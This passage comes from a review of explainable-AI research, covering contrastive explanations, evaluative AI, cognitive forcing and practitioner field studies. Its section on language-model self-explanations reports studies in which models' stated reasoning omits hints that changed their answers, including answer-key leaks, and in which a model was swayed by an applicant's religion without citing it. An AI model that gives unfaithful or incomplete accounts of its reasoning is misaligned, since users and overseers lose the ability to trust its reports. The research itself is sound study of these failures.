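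Miller admits that nobody can prove a definition of this kind correct, but he shows that his is consistent and has properties that philosophers expect of explanations. Buçinca and colleagues tested the separate question of whether people learn more from contrasts.

### Guessing what the person would have chosen

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, but asking people for one takes time and annoys them, so Buçinca and colleagues predicted it instead. They trained a simple model on the choices of people who had worked without help, and used the exercise it predicted a layperson would pick as the foil. They trained a second model on an expert's choices and used its weights to compare the foil with the recommended exercise. GPT-4 then turned the differences into a few sentences.

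The main experiment had 628 participants, who chose among seven exercises for fictional people like Natalie. They answered 5 questions without help, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more without help. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while people on their own were right about 30% of the time. The table shows how many of the last five questions each group got right on average, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

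| Help during the 14 middle questions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation, by 0.4 of a question out of five (p = 0.02). They were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. This is some of the best evidence that an idea from the study of human explanation can improve an AI system, because the comparison group received the same recommendations from the same program with a conventional explanation.

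It is less clear that the contrast itself improved learning. With a random foil, people learned barely more than with an ordinary explanation, so the form of the explanation seems to matter little without a good foil. The predicted foil also told participants which mistakes were popular, because the screen described it as the exercise that "many people" would choose, and the researchers had set up the program so that it was never the right answer. A plain warning about common mistakes, without any contrast, might have worked as well.

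Participants who saw their own choice as the foil did not learn significantly more than those given ordinary explanations, although Peter Lipton's account suggests this foil would be ideal because it shows exactly what the person got wrong. One reason may be that participants in this group received an ordinary explanation when they already agreed with the AI. The group also felt less competent and less free than participants who saw the predicted foil, perhaps because people feel micromanaged when a program corrects every answer.

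The comparison with the group that had no AI help is less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with help but report no such rule for the group without it. The exclusions should not affect the comparison between kinds of explanation much. They also measured learning only minutes after the help ended.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

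Miller has since come to doubt that a program should start with a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two hypothetical friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what speaks for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, but only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster when Miller described the two friends during a talk.

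The argument is about both control and how people think. Someone who sees a recommendation tends to fixate on it and look for reasons to accept it. If they disagree, the program can only repeat the same reasons. Miller includes contrastive explanations in this criticism and regards them as a form of persuasion, because they explain why the program's answer is better than the alternatives but never why an alternative might be right.

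Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, helps people do this. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, the program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. The doctor picks one and sees which of the patient's features support it and which count against it, then does the same for the others. Miller intends this approach for serious decisions that people make rarely and have time for. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach will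 probably take more effort.

### Weighing evidence with logarithms

An evaluative program needs a way to measure how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis is false)]

Suppose the hypothesis is that our applicant will repay, and that 60% of borrowers who repaid had savings, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. Savings are then three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so their weight is ln 3, about 1.1. If 15% of those who repaid had once missed a payment, compared with 30% of those who defaulted, a missed payment has a weight of ln 0.5, about −0.7, and counts against the hypothesis. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero.

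Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added. If 80% of all borrowers repay, the odds of repayment before any evidence are 4 to 1. Savings multiply them by 3 and the missed payment by 0.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. On the logarithmic scale this is 1.4 + 1.1 − 0.7 = 1.8. An officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake can leave it out and add up the rest.

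Adding weights this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another among borrowers who repay, and also among those who default. People with savings probably miss fewer payments, so the sum may count some of the same information twice. Le and colleagues used a model that makes this assumption.

### Testing evaluative AI

In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

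- The recommendation group saw the program's answer and the weight of evidence for and against it.
- The explanation-only group saw the same evidence, but not the answer it belonged to.
- The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, and no recommendation.

The program was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. Le and colleagues assessed these estimates with the Brier score, which is lower, and therefore better, when people are confident in right answers and unsure about wrong ones.

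| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups and took no longer. Its members followed the program's mistakes much less often than the recommendation group did. But they departed from its correct answers somewhat more often, in 24.4% of cases compared with 17.8%, a difference that was also significant.

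The explanation-only group agreed with wrong answers about as rarely as the evaluative group, so hiding the recommendation seems to have been enough to reduce overreliance. But the explanation-only group also missed many correct answers, apparently because its members could not tell which price the evidence was about. Showing evidence for all three prices solved most of that problem.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program is wrong, which in this experiment was half the time. Suppose a program were right 90% of the time and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The recommendation group would then be right in at least 74% of cases (0.9 × 82.2%). The evaluative group would be right in at most 73%, even if it were right every time it disagreed with a wrong answer. People might behave differently with a better program,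 but a lender whose software is rarely wrong should not assume that hiding its recommendations would help.

Every group in the experiment had some help, so we can't tell how often people would have agreed with the program by coincidence. Evidence can also mislead people when it is shown without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high.

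Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers in writing. Those in the evaluative group referred to the program's evidence more often than the others, who relied more on their own ideas about houses. Some noticed that two prices had similar support, which made them less sure, as Miller had hoped. The participants were laypeople judging one set of houses, and Le and colleagues expect experts to use such a tool differently.

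*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website for doctors that takes a picture of a skin lesion and shows evidence for and against each of seven diagnoses. The researchers found that its models classified lesions about as accurately as ordinary neural networks, but they did not test whether the website improves anyone's diagnoses.

### Making people think first

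Designers can also keep the recommendation and change when people see it. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors who are about to jump to a conclusion. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. The idea comes from psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. If people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the program's competence, a better explanation will not help until something makes them look at it.

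Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity for each. In one design, people had to click to see the suggestion; in another, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer; in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

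A quarter of the time, the AI mistakenly suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrates. When people saw its suggestion immediately, they followed this bad advice 64% of the time, compared with 48% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing raised the share of these cases in which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it in 49%, so cognitive forcing made up a little less than half of the difference.

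Cognitive forcing did not improve results overall. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, and on the complete task they scored 33% with it and 35% without it. They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, much as Le's evaluative group did. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

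Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system often fell from 3.78 to 3.62, and neither drop was statistically significant. People did find the system more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The rest of the evidence is correlational. People who trusted or liked the system less were better at catching its mistakes, but that could be because sceptical people check more carefully, whatever design they use.

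The researchers also looked at whether cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the complete task, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Choosing the best replacement was hard for everyone, and people who dislike such puzzles may have noticed the mistake and then given up on the rest of the task.

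The result on overreliance fits the later experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Miller objects that most cognitive forcing still leads to a single recommendation and only delays it. He also warns against treating intuition as a problem, since experts' quick judgements are often good.

### How strong the direct evidence is

A few experiments show a design from social science beating a conventional one on something more important than people's opinions. The predicted foil improved learning, evidence for all options improved the Brier score, and cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. In each case the difference was statistically significant and the comparison was with a reasonable conventional explanation rather than no explanation, which is stronger evidence than most explanation methods have.

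The gains in learning and Brier scores were small, though, and cognitive forcing did not make people more accurate overall. More methods have been developed for counterfactuals than for any other kind of explanation, but their advantage over causal explanations is mainly that people like them better. Celar and Byrne found one benefit for accuracy, which reversed when the outcome was bad. This is consistent with Haag's finding that no kind of explanation clearly outperformed the others.

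None of these experiments tests Miller's general claim that designers should build on research about how people explain things. The two ideas that reduced overreliance most clearly, hiding the recommendation and delaying it, come from research on how people make decisions, and designers could adopt both without changing the explanation. The experiment on exercise did change the explanation, but it added information about common mistakes along with the contrast. An experimenter could separate the two by giving both groups the same facts and changing only whether the text contrasts two options.

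All these participants were also laypeople in short online sessions, and most of the programs were simulated. Miller helped run the test of his own proposal, and Buçinca led both experiments on hers, so tests by other groups would be particularly valuable. It would also help to test people with something at stake. Nobody in these experiments faced a choice like that of a refused loan applicant, who reads that 2,500 euros less debt would have been enough and has to decide whether to repay that amount, look for a better-paid job or try another bank.

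## Tests of the explanations that language models give of themselves

A lender could also let a language model read applications, recommend decisions and discuss them with applicants. If our applicant asked why the lender had approved a neighbour, the model could answer that the neighbour owes half as much. It could leave out everything the two have in common, use simpler words if the applicant seemed lost, and take further questions. This conversation would fit all four of Miller's findings about how people explain things. The model's explanation could still be false, because the applicant's debts may not have influenced the recommendation.

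Afroogh and colleagues use the term "self-explanations" for the accounts that language models give of their own outputs. Many recent models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model computes each piece of text from all the text before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer. When a user asks for reasons after the answer, the model generates them the same way, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that they match the computation that produced the answer.

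### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Many papers had confused the two. They suggest that the worst case may be one in which a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

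Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to check it and can only judge whether it sounds right. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers that came with highlighted words, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program worked.

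### The persuasion objection

Miller would allow simplicity to take priority over likelihood when the goal is trust, but he still considers truth necessary for a good explanation. In a footnote, he broadens this condition to include anything the listener considers likely, so a plausible falsehood would meet it.

The objection that designing explanations for human approval rewards persuasion applies especially to language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that developers often fine-tune these models on people's preferences between outputs, and that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations.

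*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented film review to show how a program could learn to hide its reasons without anyone intending it. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. One part of the program highlights words in the review, and a second part sees only those words and judges whether the review is positive. Suppose that "Iran" appears mostly in negative reviews in the training data, so the first part treats this review as negative. If the developers trained that part to imitate highlights chosen by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, it will highlight "disappointed" instead, and the second part will return "negative".

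Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal because people who want to understand a decision have no interest in being persuaded that it was right. But they think faithfulness is insufficient too, and they do not conclude that designers should ignore social research. The highlight in the film example is faithful by the usual standard, since the second part of the program received only that word. It misleads because readers assume that the program selected the word before it reached a verdict.

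They therefore want an explanation to be faithful and to mean what readers will take it to mean. In their design, the program first judges the whole text and then looks for a passage that would lead it to the same verdict. The passage is presented only as evidence for the verdict, so readers can safely take it that way.

On this view, social criteria help a designer choose among true statements. This works well for our short formula, because the lender knows every term and can pick the relevant one. Nobody has a list of the true causes for a language model, so researchers first have to find out whether the model's own account is true.

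### Slipping a hint into the question

One popular test plants a cause that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is D".
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the model's stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

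In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, including several that were current in early 2026. He used 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. The table shows the five text hints.

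| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags label it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

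The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better. The results also depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he replaced his judge with a keyword search backed up by three other language models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

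Some switches may also be coincidences, since a model might have changed its answer without the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and produced 186 switches. If as many of the 650 switches in the first row were coincidences, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, the models would have acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases, rather than 35.5%.

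Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its reasoning texts but none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. However, Young prompted the models to select one answer, so a short reply without reasons is not necessarily misleading, whereas a refusal letter that gave other reasons would be.

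### Incomplete or false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. All explanations leave things out, and Miller's research on selection suggests that they should.

But the hint is the only difference between the two versions of the question, so by Peter Lipton's rule it explains why the model answered D rather than B. Users who never saw the first version may not ask why the model didn't answer B, but most would want to know that it had copied D from an answer key. Reasoning that justifies D without mentioning the hint therefore does badly by social criteria as well.

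Zaman and Srivastava support their objection with further tests, mainly on small models. In one, they took reasoning that the hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for D, and the argument might lead it to answer D. The argument would be a cause of the answer, but readers would not learn that the hint had made it one-sided.

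They also generated many answers to each question to see whether the reasoning would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of single attempts would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a loan applicant normally gets only one explanation. For the other two models, the 16-attempt figure stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were in data tags or visual markers.

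Omitting the hint is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that an account is unfaithful. Mentioning it shows even less about the rest of the account, because a model could acknowledge the professor's opinion and add three scientific arguments that played no part in its answer. Researchers know about the hint because they planted it, but they don't know what else influenced the answer.

### Religion in loan applications

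In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect a model's decisions about loans, jobs and university places but that the model doesn't mention. They used a language model to suggest possible factors and write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. They gave both versions to the model they were testing. They flagged a factor if it changed the share of approvals by more than chance would explain, and if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions.

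Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem when rejecting one application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving the other. Across 2,500 made-up applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed.

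Either explanation would look reasonable to an applicant who saw only one, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two. The comparison establishes a pattern but not the cause of any single decision, because a language model may decide differently when given the same application twice. Most of the effects were also small. In hiring, the flagged factors changed the share of candidates invited to interview by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for a third of the effects across all three tasks.

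The method finds such patterns whether or not the model's explanations are true. This supports Krishnan's suggestion that a regulator worried about discrimination could examine the decisions themselves.

### Using explanations to predict a model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are misled by hints less often. That may be true of the strongest models, but the models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases on average.

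Mayne and colleagues' alternative is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

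score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all gave explanations that helped on average, with scores between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

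Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

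An explanation can help with predictions without being faithful, as with the officer who predicted refusals from debts when the network was reacting to late payments. Mayne and colleagues checked for something like this by swapping each explanation for one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, from roughly 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the unrelated models' explanations were about nine-tenths as useful, so most of the benefit apparently came from sensible reasoning about the case, which any good model could supply.

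### How explanations, sources and contradictions affect reliance

Kim and colleagues studied how these fluent explanations affect readers. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of the answers they saw were wrong.

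The explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct and did not describe how Theta had reached it. The researchers had chosen the answers first, some of them wrong, and then asked ChatGPT why each one was right. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. When responses included no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

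The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta. The last column is the average of their accuracy on the right and wrong answers.

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

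Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, as in many earlier experiments with other kinds of AI. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models give. A source can only support claims about the world. An applicant could use one to check a lender's published debt limit, but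 not whether debts were the reason for the refusal.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance, so the difference could partly reflect the three questions involved.

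## Interviews and field studies of people who build and use decision systems

Most of the experiments so far gave one person an explanation and measured what that person did with it. At a lender, a developer, a risk analyst, a loan officer and a customer service agent may deal with the same score but have different questions about it, and only some of them can change it. Researchers have interviewed and observed people in such jobs to learn who gets explanations and what they can do with them.

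### Explanations that stay inside the firm

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they would want from them. The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used explanations. About a third of this second group were executives, half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

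The main audience for explanations was the engineers who built the models. They used explanations to check whether a model had learned something sensible. One company, for example, trained a program to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and found that it relied on the mouth instead, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers, three served other professionals (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the people the decisions were about.

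One organisation in the study helps banks explain their credit models. Before a bank starts using a model, its risk analysts look through feature attributions to check that the model relies on the inputs a person would use. This catches absurd models, but a faulty attribution that looks sensible would pass. Loan officers can also see attributions, but the organisation generates them after the officers have decided whether to override the model, apparently too late to help with that decision.

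Applicants do not see the attributions, but customer support staff could use them to tell an applicant something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". This format can be unhelpful. In our own example, the attributions of 20 for income, 6 for years in the job and −8 for debts would become "59% of the decision was decided by your income", although income helped the applicant. If the lender instead compared the applicant with its typical successful applicant, the 59% would go to years in the job. The applicant can't tell from the percentage which comparison the lender used.

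Organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Attributions often disagreed with what experts believed, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. One insurer wanted to tell drivers how it had priced similar drivers, so it tried a method that finds the past cases with the most influence on a prediction. The method was slow, and instead of similar drivers it tended to return a few very unusual ones who influenced everyone's predictions.

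Most of the organisations that described their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they probably cared more about explanations than the average firm. The interviews also took place before language models were common at work, and firms may show customers more explanations today.

### Do engineers understand the tools?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched data scientists use explanation tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into. Then they planted such problems in US census data from 1994, trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave each of eleven participants a model. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as people sometimes do to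 fill in missing values. This made predicted incomes jump at exactly age 38.

Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model. This interpretable model adds up its inputs like our short formula, but it can use a curve for each input instead of a fixed weight. Only four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One participant who saw the jump commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

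Everyone in this study had a tool, so it can't show whether people would have found more or fewer problems without one. Kaur and colleagues assigned the tools at random in a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, which supports firmer conclusions. They also gave about half of the participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Saying so was easy in a survey, where no customers would be affected, but the result suggests that doubts about an explanation do not necessarily affect what people do. Participants with the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable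 models.

More experience seems to make people more careful. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on the Titanic passenger list. The experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively, while the novices relied on its charts for direction. But the novices answered 81% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74% for the experts. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody in the study was older than 30, so even the experts could not have had long careers.

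Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruits, found through public forums. Most of them showed much less knowledge in interviews than their scores on an AI literacy test suggested, and were using generative AI during the study. Anyone who surveys practitioners online now has to consider this problem.

In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble explaining results to end users. Four had run a user study. Eight had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. When choosing a method, 18 considered how easy it was to implement and 16 how popular it was, but only 10 considered whether rigorous research supported it.

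Yet 15 of the 34 said that explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and note that Kaur's participants were also enthusiastic about tools they misread. The respondents may still be right, because an engineer who finds a mislabelled column through a rough attribution has benefited even if the attribution was unfaithful.

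### The questions users ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; Sarah Miller, not Tim) studied what people outside the development team want to know. They interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM, for 45 to 60 minutes each, about the users of their AI products. They guided the interviews with cards showing questions that existing explanation methods could answer, such as why the system made a prediction, why it did not make another, and what would change the prediction.

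The question of what could change without affecting the result rarely comes up in research on refusals. For example, the approved applicant with debts of 5 and a score of 22 might ask how much more she could borrow and still be approved, and the answer is 2,500 euros.

The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the cards. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the others because they did not apply to AI products in general, and sorted the remaining 24 into five more types. Existing methods therefore address most of the questions designers reported, at least in principle, but the interviews also showed that users often want an answer for a practical purpose that those methods don't serve.

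A designer of a tool that predicts late deliveries said that users need the reason for a delay because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call may solve a smaller problem. These users want to know why the delivery will be late, whereas a feature attribution explains why the model predicted a delay, and the two reasons may differ. Another designer, who worked on a tool for clinical decisions, said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". They knew how to choose treatments and wanted help with everything around that choice. A third reported that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted, so every added explanation had a downside.

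Liao and colleagues also heard that good explanations are selective and fit the listener, as Tim Miller had argued. They knew his survey, so they may have been looking for these themes. All the interviewees worked for one company and spoke on behalf of users, whose own accounts might differ. The team later turned the list of questions into a method for designers. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the method on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

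### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of what professionals do with advice that comes without reasons. At a large US teaching hospital, the researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. In each of three departments, radiologists first made their own judgement and then looked at the output of an AI tool. The tools all performed well in published tests, and none gave reasons.

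| Department | What the tool displayed | What radiologists had to work with | What they did with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around suspected nodules | Detailed CT scans that they could view in many ways | Regularly examined it and revised their judgement |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspected tumours | Mammograms, with under three minutes per patient on average | Mostly ignored it |
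| Bone age in children | An estimated age | A single X-ray of the hand | Ignored it or accepted it without much thought |

In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologists in most cases, and they were frustrated that they could not tell why. The lung specialists investigated by zooming in on the marked spot, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring slices and comparing older scans. One of them found three marks he had not expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The breast specialists, who saw over 100 patients a day, usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them.

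The lung specialists got no more explanation than the breast specialists did, so the lack of one cannot by itself account for the breast department's behaviour. It may have mattered more that a CT scan contains a lot to check, or that the breast specialists had learned from experience that most marks were useless. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory that people check advice when doing so takes little effort and is worthwhile would predict something similar.

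The three departments differed in disease, equipment, workload and software, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. The hospital could find out more by giving randomly chosen breast specialists twice as long per patient. Lebovitz and colleagues also had no long-term results for the patients, so it is unclear which specialists acted correctly. The lung specialists may have been accepting false alarms, and the breast specialists may have been saving time by ignoring them.

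### Nine infants in Trondheim

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team that was trying to find out what explanation clinicians needed. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The researchers interviewed the developers, attended their meetings, and spent 73 hours observing three clinicians at a hospital in Trondheim, who tried the system on nine infants.

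The developers first asked the clinicians what they wanted explained, and learned almost nothing. They then showed the clinicians the predictions alone to see what questions would come up. For the first infant, the model's estimate of 1% agreed with the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The estimate for the second infant was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

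The developers responded with a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch of the video. When the model estimated the third infant's risk at 8%, Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds, where the estimate was highest, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

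The clinicians seriously disagreed with the estimate for the eighth infant, which was 76% for a child they considered low-risk. Hanne watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further, and the result was poor. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder but decided to monitor the child more closely.

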